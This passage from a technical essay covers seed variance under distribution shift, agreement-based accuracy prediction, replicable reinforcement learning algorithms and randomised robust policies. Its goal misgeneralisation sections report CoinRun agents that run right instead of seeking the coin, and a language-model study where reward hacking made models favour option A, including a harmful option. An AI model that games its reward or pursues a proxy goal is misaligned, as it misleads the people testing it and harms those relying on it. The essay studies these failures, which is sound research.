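A developer could quite possibly pick an unlucky seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, scanned up to 10,000 seeds for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The overall variance was modest, but Picard found it surprisingly easy to find seeds that did much better or much worse than average. These tests used familiar data, where a developer can notice a bad seed by comparing it with others. A seed that does badly under a shift may look normal until someone tests it on shifted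 data.

A training configuration that typically generalises well can still produce poor results with some seeds. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, the two configurations that generalised best were also the two in which some seeds did much worse than others on all three sets of unfamiliar images. The order of the training examples apparently determined whether a model learned the general rule. Someone who chose one of these configurations for its typical result and then fixed a seed could still have got a poor run.

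Fixed seeds are still useful. A developer who has tested a network and found that it handles the relevant shift can use the seed to recreate that exact network. The developer can also change one part of the training setup without changing the random choices.

### Shifts where the seed hardly matters

Other researchers have found much less variation between seeds. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from a new wildlife camera. They trained at least three copies of a standard model on each. The average standard deviation between copies was 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on shifted data, which they call comparable. They left out two datasets on which they measured shifted performance on a smaller group of examples, because such scores naturally vary more. (The figures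 in their results table for the other eight datasets in fact average about 2.1 and 2.2, an even smaller difference.)

They suggest two possible reasons. Each dataset includes training data from several sources, such as several hospitals, which may reduce the seed's effect. They also used a separate set of shifted examples to choose their models, which may have excluded some bad ones. Neither reason applies to developers who train on a single source and never test on shifted examples.

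The kind of shift may matter too, since D'Amour and colleagues found their widest spread on heavily pixelated images and a narrow one on ObjectNet's natural photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a wider spread than usual among ten eye-disease classifiers when the retinal images came from an unfamiliar type of camera. Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset in WILDS, had a large spread on both familiar data (5.2 points) and shifted data (6.4 points). So the averages don't rule out a serious seed effect in a particular application.

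Accuracy can also fall sharply even when results vary little between seeds. In a WILDS task on completing computer code, average accuracy fell from 75.4% on familiar projects to 67.9% on new ones, while the standard deviation between seeds shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. A developer who judged stability by how closely the copies matched would have missed the loss they all shared.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* contains a more extreme case, in which models of quite different designs all lost accuracy. One of its tasks is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and the shift is a move to new schools. Eleven kinds of model, from decision trees to several designs of neural network, scored between 92.8% and 94.3% at familiar schools and between 55.1% and 59.2% at new ones. Every model lost more than 33 points in the move, although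 the models differed from one another by only about four points at most on either set of schools.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between choices that training leaves open and rules that it favours. Both wide and narrow spreads between seeds fit this distinction, so a narrow spread is not good evidence of stability.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

It is more useful to measure how agreement changes between familiar and shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this change can predict how accuracy will change. Measuring agreement requires the shifted inputs but not the correct answers, which are often expensive to obtain.

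The level of agreement is a poor estimate of accuracy, because models share mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet photographs but were right on only 25.9%, so any two of them must have given the same wrong answer on at least about 23% of the photographs. Baek and colleagues used agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy on a collection of satellite images, and the estimate was off by about nine percentage points.

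Their method uses a regularity that earlier researchers had found in accuracy. On many shifts, if we plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points fall close to a straight line. The line is clearest after a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, that converts each proportion into a position on the bell curve and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a model $h$,

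$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}(h)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{familiar}}(h)) + b.$$

Baek and colleagues found that when this holds for neural networks, the agreement between pairs of networks also falls on a line, with almost the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. A tester can therefore estimate $a$ and $b$ from agreement, without labels from the shifted data, and apply them to a model's accuracy on familiar data.

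For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) \approx 1.645$, the prediction for a network that is right on 95% of clear photographs is $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 \approx 1.192$, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to real accuracies, which the tester would not have, gives 87.4%.

A refined version of the method, which also uses each model's agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.45 percentage points on the foggy images and 0.27 on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches. Baek and colleagues say the error is 2% or less wherever the lines hold, but their results include an error of 3.93% on a second version of CIFAR-10. On a newer set of ImageNet photographs, a rival method based on the models' confidence had a lower error, 1.14% against 2.06%.

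This is evidence that agreement between separately trained models can carry information about stability. But Baek and colleagues compared networks with many different designs, at least 150 of them for most shifts, not copies that differ only in their seed. Ten copies of one network with nearly equal accuracy would give a cluster of points, which is hard to fit a line through. Someone with only one training setup can instead compare versions of the network saved at several stages of training, because their accuracies differ more. Baek and colleagues tried this and got errors of 2.19% and 3.61% on two shifts.

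The method worked less well on two of the WILDS datasets. On Camelyon17, networks with similar accuracy at familiar hospitals had very different accuracies at a new one, so neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. The method's average error there rose to 5.47%. On the wildlife photographs it was 4.95%, and averaging the models' confidence did slightly better. A tester can anticipate this because the points for agreement are visibly scattered. The slopes of the accuracy and agreement lines also failed to match for other kinds of model, such as decision forests and linear classifiers, even on shifts where their accuracies followed a line, so a neat line of agreement can give a wrong prediction for those models.

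Baek and colleagues report the match as an empirical observation across many datasets, and they accept that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions. The match would fail for a training recipe that always produced policies like B in the two-feature example, because agreement would stay at 100% while accuracy fell to 0%. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun come close to this, since they reliably pursue the wrong goal. Baek and colleagues tested classifiers, mostly on images, where every input has one right answer. A game-playing agent can often choose between several good actions, so a fall in agreement might reflect different styles of play. Whether the line holds for such agents is an open question.

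## CoinRun agents that reliably pursue the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. If the coin lies at the far right in every training level, the agent learns to run right, and it keeps running right when the coin is somewhere else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and called it goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. A walking robot that falls over on unfamiliar ground has a different problem, because its skill has failed.

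### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with the PPO algorithm for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. The layout varied from level to level, but the coin was always beside the right-hand wall. An agent that headed for the coin would therefore have earned the same reward as one that simply ran right.

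In the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Training on varied layouts had taught them to handle unfamiliar levels, but it had not favored the coin over the right-hand end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, testing a *CoinRun* agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right, with no information about the coin, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

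(The agents may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their own agents missed it less often than that. The two teams scored their agents differently, so their rates are not comparable.)

When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, the failure rate fell to roughly a third, and randomising more levels reduced it further. Such a small share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained newer agents to find cheese in mazes where it usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in around 10% of the levels. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish,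 1% was enough.

A short calculation shows why rare exceptions can have so little effect. Suppose the best possible return in every level is 1, and an agent that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. If a share $\alpha$ of the levels has the cheese elsewhere, this agent's average return is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 1 + \alpha\cdot 0 = 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent earns 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best return, it can stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that an agent can still have the wrong goal after training. Whether an agent learns that goal also depends on which goal is easier to learn.

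### What stays stable

When the coin moves, the CoinRun agent still runs to the right but no longer reliably collects the coin, so whether it is stable depends on which of the two is measured. A developer who reported only that the agent "behaves consistently when the coin moves" would be right about the running but could easily mislead someone who cares about the coin.

Describing the stable behaviour correctly took a further test, because in the training levels an agent that runs right also reaches the wall and the coin's usual place. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which still uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original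 location. That description fits the first test, but the result with the permeable wall shows that the agent was following a direction.

The agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose actions. Its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall and was not discernibly affected by whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin, while the policy had learned to run right.

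Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. Agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents, which had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 runs. That is a failure only if the designer wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and training did not distinguish between those goals.

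An agent's choices outside training can even be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects, including some with shapes and a colour they had never seen. For each agent, the researchers used some of its choices to fit one score per object. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Someone who has watched such an agent in some unfamiliar mazes can therefore predict much of what it will do in others, although its preferences may not be the ones its designer intended.

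### Why repetition raises no alarm

Suppose a developer has only the original CoinRun levels. The trained agent collects the coin reliably, however often the developer runs it. If training is reproducible, retraining with the same seed would produce the same agent. Changing the seed wouldn't do much to reveal the wrong goal either, because Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten seeds.

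Ten agents that all run to the right would mostly take the same actions even on levels where the coin has been moved, so the developer has to count the coins they collect as well as compare their actions.

However, ten seeds is a small sample. If a quarter of all seeds produced agents that went for the coin, a sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Seeds can also change which goal an agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes experiments with over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. In a test of 100 agents that differed only in their seed, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem.

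They attribute this mainly to the agents receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. A green line looks much like the yellow line from training to an agent that relies on the green channel, while an agent that relies on the red channel can see only the gem. Which channel an agent uses is an accident of training, an example of the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues describe.

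Some accidental preferences are rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who retrained ten times would have only about a 2% chance of producing an agent with a preference that occurs in one of every 500 runs. Retraining can reveal that training did not determine the goal, but only if someone tests the retrained agents on objects that were not in training.

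### The same failure in language models

The CoinRun agents were small networks playing a simple game, but Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same failure in language models. They turned grade-school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with three seeds. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training data and varied in position in the other. Every rewarded answer was correct in both versions, but a model trained on the first could get the full reward for correctness by always choosing A.

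The test used 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, scored roughly 67% after training on shuffled answers and chose A 33% of the time. After training on data where A was always right, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the score from always choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31% and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly stayed accurate, but size alone did not determine which models failed, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several models that did better.

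The failing models had often kept their mathematical skill. On about 29% of the test questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's written reasoning contained the correct number, but the model chose a wrong option. As in CoinRun, the stable behaviour was tied to a position. On a question unrelated to mathematics, with one harmful option and one honest one, this model picked the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. A tester who only listed the harmful option as B would have judged the model harmless, however many times they repeated the question.

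### Is a repeatable failure the better kind?

One could reply that consistent failures are preferable to random ones because they are easier to detect. Suppose one agent always runs past a coin placed off its path, while another does so at random in one run out of 200. A single suitable test reveals the first agent's failure. A tester needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the second agent fail at least once, and about 600 more after a repair to be similarly confident that it worked.

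CoinRun supports this reply up to a point. The failure was easy to describe, which suggested the simple remedy of moving some of the coins in training, and developers could check the remedy with the test that had revealed the problem. Armstrong and colleagues tried a different correction, using a program that explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and proposed two possible goals. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After more training towards that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

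But a corrected model may pass the original test and still have the wrong goal. Mishra and colleagues took models that had learned to choose A and trained them for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. Some recovered well on the maths test, while others remained biased. A model could also recover on maths and still favour A elsewhere. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for runs trained on shuffled answers from the start. The test was small, but the gap is large. Similarly, in Brown and Young's mazes, preferences learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage that rewarded a different object.

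The reply also holds only if someone runs the revealing test before the failure does harm. Langosco and colleagues were looking for examples of this failure, and they knew that the coin lay at the end of every training level. A developer who hasn't noticed such a coincidence has no particular reason to test the agent without it, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data will contain it too.

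Adversarial training can sometimes find the levels that expose a wrong goal without anyone having to guess that goal first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an automated adversary that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that always goes to the corner does worst where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary makes those levels more common in training. When the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the available levels, all the adversarial methods taught the right goal, while ordinary training did not. The strongest method still worked in all three of their games when the levels that expose the wrong goal made up only one in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level.

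These methods still work only if the adversary can reach levels that reveal the wrong goal and the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. When no training level had the cheese away from its usual place, the adversary could help only if it could edit levels to move the cheese. If a developer's simulator cannot produce the relevant situation, the agent will first encounter it in deployment.

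By then, repeatability may make matters worse. If 1,000 copies of the first agent each meet a coin off their path on the same day, all 1,000 miss it, whereas about five copies of the agent that fails occasionally would. Langosco and colleagues add that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because its skills let it reach states that the incompetent agent never would. A repeatable failure is therefore easier to deal with if the first instance is minor, visible and reversible, like a missed coin in a game. If the first instance is a serious accident, the developer can reproduce it exactly and perhaps prevent the next one, but only after someone has been harmed.

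## Reinforcement learning algorithms proved to return the same policy

Since 2023, several groups have designed reinforcement learning algorithms that provably return the same policy when a developer repeats training on new experience. The developer keeps the same seed and lets the data vary, whereas the comparison of Atari agents varied the seed. This consistency is proved, not just observed in ten training runs like that of the CoinRun agents, so we can check exactly which changes the proof covers.

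The definition behind these algorithms comes from *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022). Take two independent samples, $S_1$ and $S_2$, from a distribution $D$, and run the algorithm $A$ on each with the same internal random string $r$ (in practice, the same seed). The algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if, for every distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S_1,S_2,r}\big[A(S_1;r) \neq A(S_2;r)\big] \le \rho.$$

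With $\rho = 0.05$, the two runs return exactly the same output at least 95% of the time. (Impagliazzo and colleagues first called this reproducibility and later switched to replicability.)

A constant policy would meet this definition, and would also score perfectly on Hussing and colleagues' measure. The theorems therefore add a second guarantee that, with high probability, the policy's expected reward is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Both guarantees refer to the environment that supplied the training data.

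### Rounding with a shared random offset

Suppose an algorithm estimates how often an action succeeds. Two runs see different samples and get slightly different estimates, say 0.548 and 0.553. Rounding can make them equal, but not if a rounding boundary lies between them, such as 0.55. More data doesn't help if the true value is exactly on a boundary, because each estimate is still about equally likely to fall on either side, so the two runs disagree about half the time.

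Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this by shifting the whole grid by a random amount, which both runs take from their shared random string. Each run then replaces its estimate with the midpoint of the grid interval it falls in. Two estimates round differently only if a boundary lies between them. If they are $\Delta$ apart and the intervals have width $\alpha$, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\alpha} = \frac{0.005}{0.1} = 5\%.$$

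Rounding moves each estimate by at most half an interval, or 0.05. Wider intervals would make agreement more likely but the estimates less accurate.

The alternative is to collect more data, so that the two estimates are closer together before rounding. If the action succeeds half the time, each run needs about 12,700 trials to reduce the average gap to 0.005. Agreement 99% of the time requires an average gap of 0.001, which takes 25 times as many trials, or about 318,000. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no replicable method avoids this growth. To decide whether a coin favours heads or tails by at least $\tau$, any replicable algorithm needs on the order of $1/(\tau^2\rho^2)$ tosses, while an ordinary one needs about $1/\tau^2$.

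### From one estimate to a whole policy

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023) used this device in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* to build two algorithms for environments with a small, finite number of states and actions. The first assumes a simulator that can sample a next state for any chosen state and action, so the agent doesn't have to explore.

It is a version of value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. All estimates start at zero. In each round, the algorithm requests $m$ next states $s'_1,\dots,s'_m$ for every pair of state and action, and computes

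$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{a'}Q_t(s'_i,a')\right),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The final policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The only change from the ordinary method is the rounding.

The proof is by induction on the iterations. Two runs start with identical estimates. If their estimates are identical after some iteration, then in the next iteration both runs average the same quantity over different samples. Their averages are close, so they probably round to the same value, and the estimates remain identical.

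Every rounding has to succeed, though, and with 25 states, four actions and 50 rounds, there are 5,000 of them. To keep the total chance of a mismatch below 5%, the proof limits the chance for each one to 0.001%. The data requirement grows with the inverse square of that chance, so each estimate needs 25 million times as much data as a single estimate with a 5% chance of mismatch.

Eaton and colleagues tested the replicable algorithm in a small grid with two goals, where the agent slips sideways 30% of the time. Ordinary value iteration on different samples had produced one policy that usually reached the left goal and another that usually reached the right one. Over 150 runs, the replicable version needed several orders of magnitude fewer samples to produce identical value estimates than their theorem suggests.

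Their second algorithm, which has to explore, adapts R-max. R-max labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. Until a pair is known, the algorithm assumes that it gives the maximum reward and keeps the agent in the same state, which encourages the agent to try it. A pair normally becomes known after a fixed number of visits. If that number is 100, a run that visits a pair 99 times and a run that visits it 101 times would label it differently and then explore differently.

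Eaton and colleagues use the shared randomness to draw the threshold from a range. If the range runs from 100 to 200 and two runs have visited a pair 149 and 151 times, the threshold falls between the two counts only 2% of the time. With enough data per round, two runs probably make the same sequence of updates, so they match throughout training and at the end.

### What identical policies cost

Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, independently studied the setting with a simulator. For $N$ state-action pairs, their rounding algorithm needs on the order of $N^3$ samples, as does that of Eaton and colleagues, while ordinary algorithms need about $N$. They also prove that estimating the values takes about $N^3$ samples if every random decision uses its own independent randomness.

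Karbasi and colleagues reduce this to $N^2$ by letting the decisions share randomness. Their method starts from a weaker property, in which two runs may return different policies but have almost the same probability of returning each one. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* introduced this property, and Karbasi and colleagues adapt that paper's method for turning similar probabilities into identical results.

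One way to do this is for both runs to use the same random list of candidate policies, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. Each run takes the first candidate whose number is below the probability it assigns to that candidate. If one run assigns two policies probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the other assigns them 0.58 and 0.42, the runs choose differently about 4% of the time. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) bounds the chance of different choices by $2d/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities. However, the computing time grows exponentially with $N$ because there are so many candidate policies.

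Exploration at first seemed to need many more samples, because the bound that Eaton and colleagues proved grows with $S^7A^7$. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced this to $S^2A$ for tasks with few steps per episode. They run an ordinary exploration algorithm many times and record how often it leaves each state under-explored. Because these frequencies are averages, they are nearly the same in two training runs, and shared randomness then turns them into the same list of states to exclude from learning.

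| Method | How it gets data | Samples grow with | For 25 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Either | $SA$ | 100 |
| Rounding (Eaton and colleagues; Karbasi and colleagues) | Simulator | $S^3A^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Shared choice of policy (Karbasi and colleagues) | Simulator | $S^2A^2$ | 10,000 |
| Replicable R-max (Eaton and colleagues) | Exploration | $S^7A^7$ | 100,000,000,000,000 |
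| Leaving states out (Hopkins and colleagues) | Exploration | $S^2A$ | 2,500 |
| The same, with faster computation (Hopkins and colleagues) | Exploration | $S^3A$ | 62,500 |

The last column omits constants and the dependence on accuracy, episode length and $\rho$, so it shows only how the sample requirements compare, not the actual number of samples needed. Hopkins and colleagues prove that any replicable algorithm that explores needs at least about $S^2$ samples, which exceeds the number needed without replicability when states far outnumber actions.

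### Larger problems and weaker guarantees

Most practical problems have too many states to list. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends the guarantee to environments where $d$ numerical features describe each state-action pair, and rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The algorithm fits one weight per feature and rounds each weight with its own random offset. The theorem requires a number of exploration episodes that grows with $d^{56}$, so ten features contribute a factor of $10^{56}$.

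The same paper reports much smaller data requirements in experiments. In a pole-balancing task, a fraction of a standard dataset was enough for most of 100 runs to return identical weights. The researchers also rounded the value estimates of neural networks that play Atari games, where their theorems don't apply, and measured how often 15 separately trained agents chose the same action in recordings of expert play. Rounding increased agreement in both MsPacman and Breakout, but in Breakout the agents scored poorly and could agree "on the wrong actions". The values of different actions are often close in these games, so coarse rounding can make them equal, and the agents then presumably all choose the same default action. Combining rounding with regularisation, which discourages large weights, kept most of the agreement without a detectable loss of score.

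Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* that a replicable algorithm may return a different policy for every seed. They instead require the policy to come, with high probability, from a short list that depends only on the environment. The length of their list grows with $S^2AH^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 25 states, four actions and ten steps, that is 250,000, ignoring constants, out of about $10^{150}$ possible policies.

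To keep the list short, Zhang and colleagues change how the algorithm chooses between actions of nearly equal value. If the true values of "left" and "right" are 0.80 and 0.81, small errors can make either one look better. Their algorithm instead takes the first action, in a fixed order, whose value is within a randomly chosen tolerance of the best. If "left" comes first and the tolerance is 0.05, small errors no longer change the choice.

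Exact replicability is impossible for some simple tasks, such as learning a threshold, a rule that outputs yes whenever a number exceeds some cutoff. Rounding the cutoff to a grid of width 0.1 doesn't help if all the data lie within an interval of width 0.001, and no fixed grid is fine enough for every distribution. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) therefore studies weaker properties for yes-or-no classifiers. One is approximate replicability, which requires that two runs usually return classifiers that agree on all but a small share of inputs. Thresholds can be learned under this requirement with a modest amount of data.

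However, that share refers to the training distribution. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of training inputs and a shift makes those inputs 60% of what the system receives, they will disagree on 60% of inputs in use. A second property, pointwise replicability, avoids this problem because two runs will probably give the same answer on any single input, including one that the training source never supplies. The shared answer may still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, because the accuracy guarantee covers only the training distribution.

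*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) applies a stricter requirement to agents that repeatedly choose between options while staying within set limits. Two runs must follow the same strategy in every round with high probability.

### When the training data shift

Impagliazzo and colleagues state that their guarantee "only applies to in-distribution samples". Within the same distribution, a replicable algorithm usually returns a result that doesn't depend on quirks of its particular sample, so the result's error on the training data is close to its error on new data.

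An appendix to *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses what happens when the source changes between two trainings. Suppose one run uses $m$ examples from a distribution $D_1$ and the other uses $m$ examples from $D_2$. The total variation distance $\delta$ between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Two distributions at distance $\delta$ have a common part $D$:

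$$D_1 = (1-\delta)D + \delta D', \qquad D_2 = (1-\delta)D + \delta D''.$$

So each example comes from the common part with probability $1-\delta$, and all $2m$ examples do with probability $(1-\delta)^{2m}$. When that happens, both runs have in effect trained on samples from $D$. The algorithm is replicable for every distribution, including $D$, so in this case the runs agree with at least its usual probability $p$. Ignoring any agreement in the remaining cases gives

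$$\Pr\big[A(S_1;r) = A(S_2;r)\big] \ge (1-\delta)^{2m}\,p.$$

(The lemma uses the symbol $\rho$ for the probability of agreement, written $p$ here, although the paper's main definition uses $\rho$ for the probability of disagreement. In that notation, $p = 1-\rho$.)

With 1,000 examples per run, the factor $(1-\delta)^{2m}$ is 0.98 when $\delta = 0.00001$ and 0.14 when $\delta = 0.001$. An algorithm that agrees 95% of the time without a shift is therefore guaranteed to agree at least 93% of the time after the smaller shift, but the guaranteed minimum is only 13% after the larger one. Many realistic shifts are far larger. When the share of men among the speech recogniser's users rose from 50% to 80%, $\delta$ was 0.3, which makes the factor less than $10^{-300}$ for 1,000 examples.

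Two runs can agree much more often than the lemma's bound guarantees. Bun and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight for particular algorithms, and it is loose for the rounded estimate. With 1,000 trials per run, a grid of width 0.1 and an action that succeeds half the time, two runs agree about 82% of the time. A shift of $\delta = 0.001$ changes the true success rate by at most 0.001, which adds at most one percentage point to the chance of disagreement. The runs still agree at least 81% of the time, while the lemma guarantees only 11%.

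The bound also weakens as the sample grows, and replicable algorithms need large samples. With the 12,700 trials that gave 95% agreement in the rounding example, a shift of 0.001 reduces the guarantee to practically zero.

If the data source and seed stay the same, these results give a developer who retrains every month some assurance that last month's tests still apply, including any tests under shift. The lemma extends this assurance to very slight changes in the source. The developer can also compare the new weights with the old and repeat the tests if the weights differ. An outside auditor who has the algorithm and its seed could do the same after training on independently collected data.

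But the lemma bounds only the chance that two trainings return the same policy, not how that policy behaves on new inputs or how much reward it loses there. Getting the same policy after retraining on shifted data may even be undesirable. If a road layout changes so that the correct turn is now left, a developer who retrains on the new layout wants a different policy.

### A state that training never visited

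Suppose a delivery robot learns its route in a building where one door is always locked. The room behind the door is a state the robot never reaches, so replicable R-max keeps treating every action there as unknown. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.9, the algorithm assigns each of the four actions there the same value, $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

The policy still needs an action for that room. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, which might be "forward", every training run on a fresh sample returns that action. The policy can also be optimal in the training building, because an action in a room nobody can enter doesn't affect reward.

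Now someone unlocks the door, and there is a staircase directly ahead. The robot goes forward and falls, and so does a second robot trained with the same algorithm on different data. The guarantee still holds, because both runs returned the same policy and that policy was near-optimal in the training environment.

The algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues also ignores states that a good policy can reach but rarely visits. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth at most 1 point, and the developer accepts an average loss of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ points. The algorithm can then ignore a set of states that such a policy enters in fewer than 1% of episodes, because even losing all ten points in those episodes lowers the average score by less than 0.1. If a shift makes every episode start in one of those states, ignoring them could lose all ten points every time.

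Rounding itself can determine how a policy behaves after a shift. In the policies with two features, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in training and $-x_1$ in use. Ridge regression, which the linear algorithm uses to fit its weights, slightly penalises large weights, so it gives both features a weight of about 0.5 whatever the seed. Rounding on a grid of width 0.1, with a separate random offset for each weight, then moves each weight to somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55.

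Suppose one seed gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53. When $x_1 = +1$ in training, the score is $0.47 + 0.53 = 1.00$, which has the right sign. After the shift, the score is $0.47 - 0.53 = -0.06$, which has the wrong sign. Another seed might give weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and a shifted score of +0.06. Training is still perfectly replicable, even though about half of all seeds produce a policy that is right on every shifted input and the rest produce one that is wrong on all of them.

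Eaton and colleagues describe their work as orthogonal to research on robustness. Robust methods search for policies that perform well in the worst of a stated range of environments, but two runs of the same method need not return the same policy.

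## Policies that are more robust because they are randomised

The policy with the best worst-case score can have no output reproducibility. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, against an opponent who knows the player's policy. If the policy always plays rock, the opponent plays paper and wins every round, and any other fixed choice loses in the same way. If the policy instead picks each throw with probability 1/3, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, it wins, draws and loses with equal probability whatever the opponent does, so it averages 0.

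With the average score as the target and the opponent's behaviour as the modifier, the uniform policy is stable at a tolerance of zero. The average score of a player who always plays rock can be anything from −1 to 1. A rule that demanded identical outputs would approve this player and reject the uniform one. (Stability has a price here too. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the uniform policy still averages 0, while a player who always chose paper would win every round.)

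### When the same view needs different actions

Randomness can help even without an opponent. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that look identical. The left door is correct in one room and the right door in the other. A correct choice earns 1 point and takes the robot to the other room, while a wrong choice loses 1 point and leaves it where it is. A deterministic policy that uses only the current view always picks the same door. It chooses correctly at most once and then gets stuck, so over 100 steps it scores −98 at best. A policy that picks a door by tossing a coin scores 0 on average.

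*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a general result that, when observations hide part of the state, the best random policy without memory can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one without memory. A robot that remembered its last move could alternate between the doors and score at least 98, which is better than it would do by tossing a coin.

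An attacker who corrupts the observations can create the same difficulty. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) presents a small task with only eight deterministic policies, none of which does better under attack than choosing between two actions at random. The policy that is best without an attacker gets zero reward under attack.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that unfamiliar conditions can also hide part of the state. An agent trained in a limited number of environments can't tell which of many possible environments it is in, even if its sensors show everything around it. For example, a delivery robot that has learned to leave by the left door may be sent to a new building where that door is locked. If its policy is deterministic and has no memory, it will keep trying the same door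 forever.

### A vote over noisy copies

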